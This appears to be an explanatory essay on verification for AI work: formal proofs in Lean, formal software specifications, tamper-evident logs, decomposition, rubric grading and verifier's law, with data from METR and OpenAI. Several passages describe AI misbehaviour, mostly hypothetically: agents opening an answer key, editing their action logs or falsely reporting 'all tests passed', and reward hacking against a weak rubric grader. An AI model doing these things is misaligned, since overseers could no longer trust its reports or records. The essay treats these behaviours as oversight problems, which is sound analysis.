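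Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored 19,265 O\*NET tasks on a different scale. High scores go to *execution*, or producing something such as a draft or a calculation, and low scores go to *evaluation*, or judging whether work is correct. The scale describes what the worker does, not how hard the worker's answer is to check. For example, checking a document against a fixed standard counts as evaluation, even though a second person could confirm the verdict quickly.

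Language models did the scoring here too, but Gan compared the scores with people's. Four people rated 200 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the model's scores. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.806 with the average of the four people's ratings. That is close to the highest correlation any scorer could expect, about 0.89, because the average is noisy. When Gan left out one person at a time, the model always predicted the average of the other three better than the person left out did.

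On average, any two of the four people rated the same task 23.8 points apart on a 100-point scale, with a correlation of 0.52. In a separate check on 500 tasks, two language models' ratings had a correlation of 0.991. An overseer who saw only the models' ratings would think the scale is much more clear-cut than people find it. Gan also notes that no external criterion can show which ratings are right, so the human check supports the rubric only as a summary of human opinion.

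### Three tasks on every measure

Suppose an overseer wants to profile three tasks: fixing a bug, picking a company that will double in value within ten years, and writing a conference paper. The figures in the table are invented, except for the committees' kappa, which comes from NeurIPS.

| Measure | Bug fix, checked by tests | Company pick, checked by its later value | Paper, judged by a committee |
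|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Checking cost / production cost | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Time until the answer resolves | 10 minutes | 10 years | No event settles it |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 10% | 0% | No agreed standard |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 70% | 0% | No agreed standard |

The kappa for the bug fix measures agreement between two separately written test suites, since running the same suite twice would give an uninformative kappa of 1. The zeros for the company pick assume that the accounts are honest.

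To get a single number, the overseer could convert each row to a score out of 10 and average the scores. The first score is kappa times 10, and the last two are each the share of wrong answers rejected, times 10. Suppose any cost ratio below 0.1 scores 10, any answer that resolves within a day scores 10, and a wait of ten years scores 0. The bug fix then scores 8, 10, 10, 9 and 3, and the company pick scores 10, 10, 0, 10 and 10, so both average 8.

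A developer could start training on the bug fixes today, but by the end of training most wrong fixes would pass. The verdicts on the company picks would be reliable, but the first would arrive in ten years. If the developer only wants to check answers, not train on the verdicts, the last row doesn't apply, and the averages become 9.25 for the bug fix and 7.5 for the company pick.

The paper has scores in only two rows. Its 3.4 for agreement and 10 for cost average 6.7, which looks respectable only because the average ignores the missing rows. The cost ratio also depends on who wrote the paper. If people spent 400 hours writing it and the committee spent 20 hours reading it, the ratio is 0.05. If an AI system wrote it for the price of one hour's work, the ratio is 20. If the paper contains a proof, the proof needs its own column, because one committee may miss a mistake in it that the other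 can demonstrate.

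## How can a task be made easier to check?

A proof is easier to check after *formalisation*, which means rewriting it in a formal language so that a program can check every step and anyone can repeat the check. This can catch mistakes that a committee might miss even after twenty hours on the paper. Other methods are *instrumentation*, which means recording what happens at the time so that nobody has to guess later, and *decomposition*, which means splitting a large question into parts small enough to check.

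### How Lean checks a proof

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) explains Lean with a small theorem about whole numbers: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem in Lean's language and then gives commands called *tactics*. One command derives a ≤ c from the two assumptions. The next applies the rule that anything at most c is also at most c + 1.

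Lean uses these commands to build a *proof term*, which spells out the whole derivation. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the proof term against Lean's logical rules. Tactics can run long searches and have bugs, but the kernel checks only the proof term, so a bug can at worst produce a term that the kernel rejects. No choice of tactics will prove that a + 1 ≤ c, for example, because the claim fails when a, b and c are all 2.

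Anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem, but not the proof's author. This suits work by AI systems, since it doesn't matter how the model found the proof. The reader should also check for `sorry`, a keyword that makes Lean provisionally accept an unproved step. Quartz (2026) reports that `sorry` did not appear in the Lean proofs of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026.

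Research mathematics has a lot to gain from easier checking. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an internal model's attempts at ten research problems, notes that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. To translate an informal sentence, someone has to choose a formal definition for every term and write out the assumptions that a human reader would fill in. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, for example, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. A translator who uses natural numbers can therefore prove that a − b is never negative, which is false for integers. Contradictory assumptions are worse because they make any conclusion provable. If a theorem begins "let n be a whole number above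 5 and below 4", Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such n exists.

People still have to read the statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI's August document is 249 pages long. A reader who only wants to know whether the results hold can instead read the formal statements and the definitions they use. A leaderboard on Lean's website likewise adds new problems only after a careful review but verifies solutions automatically.

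A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof published beside it. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a user gave ChatGPT a bad argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x = 0. When the user asked for this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check on the written argument would have believed a false factorisation.

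The same thing happened with a much larger proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The company published a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives by assuming control of four more derivatives of the input. The closest estimates in the Lean code need five, so they are weaker. In place of another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

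Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on Lean, provided that the formal theorem is the right one. But a new paper that uses the four-derivative estimate can't rely on Lean for it, because the code that Bastounis and colleagues examined doesn't establish that estimate.

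They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than Turing's halting problem. As with the halting problem, this means only that no single method can resolve every case. A specialist can still confirm that one page of definitions means what it should.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Formal proofs can also check software, which is otherwise checked with incomplete test suites. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

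One task concerns a plotting program that cut off parts of some histograms because it calculated the plot's edges from a simplified list of points. The specification requires every point to lie within the plot's bounding box and at least one point to lie on each side. Without the second requirement, a program that always used a box a million units wide could be proved to meet the specification for any ordinary plot, even though it would be useless.

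The fix also has to be expressed in a language that a verifier can handle. Proving facts about every function that the new code calls would take too long, so each unchanged function gets an *axiom*, an assumption about what it does. In the histogram task, the axiom is that a certain function, in one of its modes, returns all the points in order. The verifier then tries to prove from the axioms that the new code meets the specification for every allowed input.

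A language model wrote the specifications, with access to the issue, the developers' correct patch and the hidden tests. Mechanical checks then confirmed that the corrected code met each specification, while the old code and most versions of the corrected code with one small change did not. Other language models tried to write wrong code that would still meet a specification, and looked for inputs on which the specification and the repaired program disagreed. The specifications therefore describe a fix that already existed, which a new bug report doesn't come with.

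Ma and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 tasks. Where the table gives a range, it covers three different verifiers.

| What the model received | What counted as a pass | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Issue only | Hidden tests | 85.0% |
| Issue only | Hidden tests and an audit | 58.2% |
| Issue, with instructions to write its own formal specification | Hidden tests | 83.8–85.6% |
| Reference specification in structured English | Hidden tests | 97.8% |
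| Reference specification in structured English | Hidden tests and an audit | 80.0% |
| Reference formal specification | Hidden tests | 94.0–96.2% |
| Reference formal specification | Hidden tests and a proof | 93.6–95.0% |

In the audit, a language model wrote new tests for each patch that had passed, and a test counted only if the patch failed it and the developers' fix passed. The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues report 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 tasks. Some of the 134 may be acceptable, because the audit treats the developers' choice as correct even where the issue leaves the behaviour open.

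With the reference formal specification, the model passed the hidden tests on an average of 95.1% of tasks, and on 94.2% it both passed the tests and had a proof. Patches written to a formal specification therefore almost always survived the stricter check, but that check was a proof rather than the audit that overturned the 134. Unlike the audit, a proof can't catch faults in behaviour that the specification leaves open. The specification also revealed which functions to change. That information alone raised the score from 85.0% to 88.2%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the specification.

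The model did no better when it wrote its own specification. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed a review by other models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the required behaviour. If a fix involves three functions and the specification describes two, a program can meet the specification and still be wrong. Formalisation therefore moves much of the difficulty from checking the code to checking the specification. This helps when the specification is shorter and clearer than the code, as it is for the bounding box.

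The proof also covers only the code in the verifier's language, while users run the Python version. For the reference solutions, Ma and colleagues compared the two versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs and had language models review whether they matched, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the versions are equivalent. The method worked with all three verifiers on 242 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In 22 of the other 24, the change had no effect that a specification could express, usually because it only renamed or moved code.

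### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, compared with all ten of the August results.

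A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and affected the two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but a paper could still contain the error alongside a correct Lean proof.

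Readers could use the Lean proofs to decide where to look first. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the mathematician Alex Townsend says that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about serious errors among the more than half without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, so people were left to do almost all the checking in his field.

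That checking could take far more work than producing the manuscripts did. The average result took the model the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, and the guide to the collection alone is about 40 pages long. Formalising a result in Lean can take little time by comparison. Mint reports that the model took 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. If every result were like that one, Lean proofs would add about a fifth to the time spent finding the results. The others may be harder to formalise, perhaps because Lean's library lacks the definitions they need.

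A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is new or important, or help people understand it. Aryal compiled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's Lean library and found that 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them. The figure was 13% for mathlib, Lean's main library, which people wrote and reviewed. Many of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs therefore served no useful purpose, since such claims normally let a proof establish something once and reuse it.

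The proofs also don't show how often the model fails. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Proofs that outsiders can't read are even less useful. Hindustan Times reports that on 26 October OpenAI claimed to have a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework for particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

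### Recording a fact before it disappears

Recording what happens during a task can make it easier to check. Suppose a laboratory stores blood samples at −80 °C over a weekend. On Monday the samples are frozen, but they would also be frozen if they had warmed to −20 °C on Saturday, which might have damaged them, and then cooled again. Without a record, nobody can tell whether this happened. If a sensor logs the temperature every ten minutes, anyone can find out by reading the file.

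The log can be wrong in several ways. If the freezer door stays open for six minutes, there is a 40% chance that no reading is taken during that time. The sensor may sit against the cold back wall while the samples near the door warm up. If the sensor reads five degrees too low, it can record unsafe temperatures as safe, and if its clock is an hour fast, the laboratory may blame the wrong shift. Staff can place a second sensor of a different make near the door, compare both with a reference thermometer and take a reading every minute. Even an accurate log only records temperature, which is a proxy for whether the proteins in the blood still work.

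The sensor also has to be running at the time, so no instrument installed now will show what killed the patient of 1840. Aryal recalls that the astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of planets and stars, and that Johannes Kepler later used those records to test his laws of planetary motion. Kepler couldn't have gone back to observe Mars on a night twenty years earlier. Brahe's records could be used to answer questions that nobody had asked when he made them, which is a reason to record more than today's checks require.

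Work done in software is easier to record. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interlock*, had AI agents carry out office tasks in a workspace of files. They saved a copy of the workspace before and after each attempt, so a judge could see every change. They then compared two judges that used the same model and grading criteria. One read a fixed text version of the two copies and their differences. The other could open the files and write programs to check them, for example by adding up a budget again.

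The two judges each picked successful attempts from the same pool. The researchers trained a copy of one 27-billion-parameter model on each selection, then tested both copies on independently written tasks.

| Training data | AutomationBench | JobBench Main | JobBench Easy | Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.33 | 14.11 | 54.46 | 73.96 |
| Attempts that the text-only judge accepted | 13.17 | 15.14 | 56.53 | 75.28 |
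| Attempts that the judge with tools accepted | 18.33 | 18.46 | 61.10 | 77.85 |

The judge with tools wrote only about 11% more text. The comparison covers one model, but it suggests that keeping a record isn't enough if the verifier can't examine it properly.

Before-and-after copies also miss some actions. If an agent sends an email to the wrong customer, or opens the answer key and closes it, the files may look the same. A log of every action would catch both, unless the agent can edit the log. To make edits detectable, each log entry can include a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the previous entry. Changing entry 12 changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. To hide the change, the agent would have to rewrite every later entry, and an overseer who keeps the latest fingerprint on another machine would notice.

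The fingerprints show that nobody has altered an entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true. If the agent wrote "all tests passed" without running them, the log will preserve the false claim. It is therefore better to take records from the systems that carry out the actions, such as the mail server or the test runner, than from the agent's own reports.

A *simulator* shows what would happen under different choices. An engineer can have a simulated robot arm pick up a glass 10,000 times and count how many it drops. But the count measures only how the arm performs in the simulator. If the simulated glass is less slippery than a real one, the arm will seem safe and then drop real glasses. Training in the simulator makes this worse, because the arm may learn a grip that depends on the extra friction. Fifty attempts with real glasses would reveal a large gap between the simulated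 and real drop rates.

### Splitting a question into parts

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people could solve a large problem by breaking it into small questions, each of which someone could answer without seeing the rest. Paul Christiano's proposed training scheme, *iterated amplification*, builds on this idea. A person answers a hard question with help from several copies of a model, and developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly. The person repeats the process with copies of the new model.

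Suppose a model answers questions about ten pages of text correctly 98% of the time. A person combines four of these answers, also without error 98% of the time, to answer a question about 40 pages. The next model learns to answer 40-page questions alone, and the person combines four of its answers to cover 160 pages. If mistakes are independent and any one makes the final answer wrong, accuracy is 90% (0.98⁵) at 40 pages and 65% (0.98²¹) at 160.

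Because each part is short, the person can recheck a sample of the parts to estimate how often they are wrong. They can use that error rate to decide how far to trust the final answer, but to correct the answer they have to find the specific mistakes. In a debate, the judge has less to check because they follow only the disputed part.

Some faults can't be found by checking each part separately. If a clue in chapter 2 of a detective story contradicts the solution in chapter 19, readers who each see one chapter won't notice unless whoever divided up the checking thinks to ask about it. Obfuscated arguments are even harder to check, because examining the steps doesn't reveal which one is wrong.

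Claim-by-claim fact checking is a simpler kind of decomposition. The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" contains at least three claims: that she was born in Warsaw, that she won two Nobel Prizes, and that both were in physics. The first two are true, but one of the prizes was in chemistry. A reader who judges the sentence as a whole may accept it because most of it is familiar, while someone checking each claim separately has to look up the third.

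A list of a text's claims can't include what the text leaves out, and true claims can still mislead. "Nine in ten patients recovered after taking the drug" may be accurate, but if nine in ten also recover without the drug, readers will wrongly conclude that it helped. A checker can catch this by listing what the text implies as well as what it states, but deciding what a reader will infer takes judgment.

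### How AI systems write rubrics

A *rubric* lists separate criteria for grading an answer. Rubrics suit work such as reports and plans, which have no single correct answer to compare with. Writing a good rubric for each task used to take an expert, but AI systems now write rubrics in large numbers for training.

Hao and colleagues start from a map of what a task requires. The map links evidence to the decisions that depend on it, and each decision to everything that must change as a result. For example, booking the right flight for an employee isn't enough if the schedule and the budget still show the old plan. Separate AI agents use the map to create the files, the request and the rubric.

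Two reviews then check for opposite faults. One traces each of the original requirements through the files, the request and the rubric, which can reveal a requirement missing from every later step. The other uses only the rubric and the material the solver will see, and rejects any criterion the solver couldn't have known about. A model then attempts the task, and a judge assesses both the attempt and the task's quality. The process produced 3,278 tasks on which two models each succeeded at least once.

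One of these tasks shows why criteria need to check the parts of an answer against the evidence. A model had to schedule training for six employees. In one attempt, the schedule matched the published timetable, so the attempt would have passed a criterion that only compared the two. But the model had left out two employees, put a class outside the permitted hours and assigned an instructor whose credential had expired four days before the class.

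*DataPraxis* (Jia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics for data analysis from two kinds of evidence. The first comes from AI agents that explore a dataset step by step, while another agent checks each finding before any agent builds on it. The second comes from two other models that solve the finished task independently, since a good solver may take a different route. A validator then checks that each criterion is grounded in the data, can be assessed from the final output, and clearly states what counts as satisfactory. Criteria that fail are revised, and dropped if they still fail.

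Using a rubric makes grading more consistent, but it leaves out qualities that are hard to describe. If nobody can say in advance what would make an analysis insightful, the rubric won't include insight.

### Do rubric scores match expert judgment?

Both systems improved the models that trained on the accepted attempts. Jia and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model, for example, rose from an average of 48.36 to 60.39 across three benchmarks. But AI models graded the answers on those benchmarks, and a GPT model graded them on two of the three that Hao and colleagues used. The gains therefore show mainly that work that meets one AI-graded standard also tends to meet another. The panel that exposed reward hacking against a weak rubric grader also consisted of AI models, not experts.

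To test a rubric directly, experts can compare pairs of reports without seeing the rubric scores. Suppose two experts prefer the same report in 75% of pairs. If the rubric agrees with an expert in 73% of pairs, it predicts that expert's preference about as well as a second expert would, but if it agrees in 55%, it is little better than a coin toss. As with any verifier, the test should cover reports written after training as well as before.

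### Does the checkable version replace the task?

Critics of all these methods say people end up pursuing the version of a task they can check and forget the one they cared about. Defenders reply that a partial check still removes errors. Who is right depends on what happens to the qualities nobody checks.

Suppose that 30 of 100 reports misstate a fact and another 20 give bad advice. A fact check catches 24 of the 30, and the writers correct them. If the advice stays the same, the number of bad reports falls from 50 to 26. But if the writers focus on passing the check and the number of reports with bad advice rises from 20 to 50, up to 56 reports are bad, even though fewer misstate a fact.

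A check that only filters finished work can't make the work worse, but readers may become careless if they think a "verified" label covers more than it does. For example, the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result supports the theorem but not every estimate in the paper. Training against a check is riskier because it changes the work.

An overseer can look for signs of both.

| What to compare | The check has replaced the task | The check is removing errors |
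|---|---|---|
| Score and blind verdicts from experts | The score rises and the verdicts don't | Both rise |
| Faults that the check doesn't cover | More common than before | No more common than before |
| Range of the work | Fewer claims, easier problems or weaker statements | Much the same as before |
| Reviewers' reading | They stop reading once the check passes | They spend the time saved on the unchecked parts |

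A fact-checked report can score 100% for accuracy by making five safe claims instead of forty useful ones, so an overseer should record how many claims each report makes as well as how many are true. Similarly, someone who didn't write a formal specification should list what its users need and mark which of those needs it covers.

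## Does AI improve fastest where checking is cheap?

Developers put a lot of work into writing formal specifications and good rubrics, partly because they expect AI to improve fastest on tasks that a program can check. Measures of which jobs AI could learn, such as the RL Feasibility Index, also rely on this idea.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei named the idea *verifier's law* in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). He claims that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check.

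Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly guesses answers to a problem, scores them and tries to improve on them. One problem it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. This problem has all five properties that Wei thinks make a task easy to train on.

| Property | How the hexagon problem meets it |
|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees that a smaller outer hexagon is better. |
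| Fast to verify | A program can quickly check that no hexagons overlap or stick out. |
| Scalable to verify | It can check thousands of arrangements at the same time. |
| Low noise | The same arrangement always gets the same score. |
| Continuous reward | An outer side of 3.95 beats one of 4, so valid arrangements can be ranked. |

Most benchmarks lack the last property because they score each answer only as right or wrong. Wei points out that averaging over many tasks largely solves this, since a model that solves 37 of 50 tasks ranks above one that solves 36. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

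AlphaEvolve has to solve only one problem, so its method doesn't have to work on others, but a model in ordinary training has to do well on tasks it hasn't seen. AlphaEvolve therefore shows how easy checking helps a search, and is weaker evidence about how it affects training.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (2025), compares AI with the computers of the 1980s, which automated work that people could specify as rules, such as bookkeeping. Nobody can write down complete rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, but people can check the answers, so developers can train a neural network to do it.

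Karpathy asks whether an AI system can practise a task. To practise, the system must be able to start again (the task is *resettable*) and make many attempts (*efficient*), and an automatic process must be able to score each attempt (*rewardable*). These conditions add to Wei's list, which is mostly about judging the result. For example, it is easy to see whether a rocket has landed upright, but hard to practise landing one because each failed attempt destroys a rocket.

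### Why cheap checks should help

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model after each batch of scored attempts, so the number of scores limits how much the model can learn. If a test takes ten seconds and a developer runs 1,000 tests at a time, the developer gets about 8.6 million scores a day. A hundred reviewers who each spend eight hours a day on half-hour checks produce 1,600.

Noise makes each verdict less informative. Suppose a verifier gives the wrong verdict at random on 30% of answers. If one way of solving a problem works 60% of the time and another works 50%, the verifier passes the first 54% of the time and the second 50%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 4, so detecting it takes about six times as many attempts.

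Even many reliable pass/fail checks don't help a model learn if every attempt fails. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, 700 attempts give it about a 50% chance of at least one success to learn from. If its chance is one in a million, all 700 attempts will almost certainly fail, and pass/fail checking will give the training algorithm nothing to reinforce. A continuous score can help by showing which failures came closest.

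### Three versions of the claim

People use verifier's law to support at least three claims. The first is about *ease of training*. Once a developer decides to train a model on a task, they need less computing power and fewer attempts if the task is easy to check. The second is about *speed of progress* across the industry, which also depends on which tasks developers decide to train models on. The third is about the *ceiling*, or how good AI can eventually become at the task.

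Easy checking doesn't guarantee fast improvement. It is easy to train a program to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but after that it can't improve. Anyone with a computer can instantly check the factors of a 600-digit number, but training hasn't produced a fast way to find them, and nobody knows whether one exists.

Wei's first sentence is about how easily AI can be trained to solve a task, and his second is about which tasks AI will eventually solve. "Proportional" is too strong, because verifiability has no unit that would let us call one task twice as verifiable as another. The second claim is hard to refute, since a defender can reply that any task AI fails to solve must be impossible. Wei's deadline of a few years makes it easier to test.

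Karpathy mostly writes about how fast AI improves. He says that it progresses rapidly on verifiable tasks, possibly beyond the best experts, but lags on creative and strategic work. For tasks that nobody can check automatically, developers have to hope that skills carry over from other training, or train the model to imitate examples.

AI can also be expected to reach a higher level on checkable tasks. A model that imitates people's work is unlikely to get much better than they are, but a verifier can reward an answer that is better than any in the training data. AlphaEvolve, for example, could search for the best arrangement of eleven hexagons without anyone knowing it beforehand. However, this advantage applies only to what the verifier measures. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include the time people spend watching videos, which a service can measure to the second, but more watching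 isn't always good for the viewer.

### Progress in mathematics and code

Programming is the best-documented case. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the length of task leading models could complete, measured by the time a human programmer needs. The estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, which would put the doubling time between about 3.5 and 5.6 months.

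This rate seems fairly solid, even though the horizons are uncertain. METR takes a task's length to be the average time of the people who completed it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times, including errors from leaving out people who tried and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times were systematically wrong, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

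METR's original tasks all had to be scorable by a program. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own warning that this requirement tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgments. The trend therefore shows rapid progress on tasks that are easy to check, but provides no comparison with tasks that are harder to check.

Wei's evidence has the same gap. He argues that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says benchmarks without his first four properties would struggle to become popular, so his sample contains hardly any tasks that are difficult to check.

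Mathematics is a less clear example than it seems, because a program can check the final answer to a competition problem, but checking a research proof in ordinary prose takes an expert. Fewer than half of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had Lean proofs. If most of the others are correct, as Sutherland expects, the model can also do mathematics that is hard to check. Perhaps it learned to do this on problems that are easy to check, in which case easy checking in one part of a subject can speed up progress in the rest.

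### METR's harder and more open-ended tasks

In November 2026, METR published results on tasks with and without a clear check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

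In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 perform at a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps a design can meet METR's bar without being something its staff would use.

Counting only useful designs can also hide progress. Suppose the average design improves from 2 out of 10 to 5 out of 10 in a year, and researchers use only designs that score at least 7. They might use none in either year, even though the average score has more than doubled. METR's change of verdict shows that models did improve at this task. But "borderline above the bar" isn't a number, so we can't tell whether they improved faster or slower than they did at coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify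 tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Competent philosophers often disagree about how good an argument is, so some of the gap could come from a difference in standards.

### Which research tasks OpenAI's agents complete

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports how well AI agents do the work OpenAI's researchers give them. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

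The rates varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work given to the agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
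| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users, has the lowest rate in the table. Yet it should be fairly easy to check, since tests can show whether the answers are right and how fast they arrive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives rates for broader categories from August to October. Agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, where quality is partly a matter of judgment, but on only 43% of infrastructure tasks.

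These differences depend on who or what judged each kind of work, and how strictly. Suppose agents write 40% of messages and 40% of programs properly. If tests catch every faulty program, the measured success rate for programs is 40%. If readers miss half of the faulty messages, the measured rate for messages is 70%. A category can therefore have a high measured success rate because its failures are hard to see.

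The agents may also lack information. Serving code has to fit a company's private systems, which a model can't have learned much about from public examples. The code may therefore be hard to write even if someone with access to those systems can easily check it.

The rise from 23% to 46% is also uncertain because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If agents' success rates stayed at 60% on routine tasks and 10% on difficult ones, increasing the routine share of delegated tasks from 26% to 72% would still double the overall success rate from 23% to 46%. If researchers instead gave better agents harder tasks, the rise understates the agents' improvement.

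OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing which ideas to test, and at judging code, data and scientific writing. This fits verifier's law, since the value of a research idea may take months to become clear. But the researchers are comparing themselves with the agents, and one of them told OpenAI that he wasn't at all confident the advantage would last.

### Persuasion

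Persuading people seems to require judgment, yet Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The audience decides whether persuasion has worked. An organiser can count donations within minutes, so donations meet most of Wei's conditions when used as a training signal. It takes much longer to find out whether the arguments were honest or the money went to a good cause. The finding fits verifier's law if the task is to get a donation, but the number of donations is only a proxy if the task is to give people good reasons.

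The finding also doesn't show that easy checking produced the skill. Models learn from a huge amount of persuasive writing, and they may have become persuasive by imitating it before anyone scored them on persuasion.

### A lower curve or a slower one?

The philosopher Toby Ord holds that AI progress follows a lower curve on tasks that are harder to check. This could mean that AI is behind on these tasks but improving at the same rate, or that it is also improving more slowly.

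In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares AI performance on benchmarks with performance on work inside AI companies. At Google, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

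Part of the gap arises because METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If the people at Google and OpenAI are ten times faster, a gap of three or four times remains.

If horizons on benchmarks and real work both double every four months, a 33-fold gap means real work is about 20 months behind. If horizons on real work double only every eight months while benchmark horizons still double every four, the gap grows to about 260-fold in two years. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. But four months is a short time, and researchers may have delegated different tasks by the end of it.

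Naam's gap isn't a direct measure of checkability either. The METR paper that Witkin quotes lists other ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. For example, none of METR's tasks involve working with other AI agents, and few involve using a limited resource efficiently. Any of these differences could make real work harder for AI even if checking it took no effort.

Evidence from Anthropic supports a more optimistic view. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI development was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of their conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research. If AI is speeding up research as a whole,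 it may already be good at work that no program can score.

AI could speed up research even if it helped only with work that is easy to check. If half of researchers' time goes on checkable work such as coding, and AI reduces that half to almost nothing, research would go about twice as fast. METR also measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

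### Other reasons why checkable tasks might improve faster

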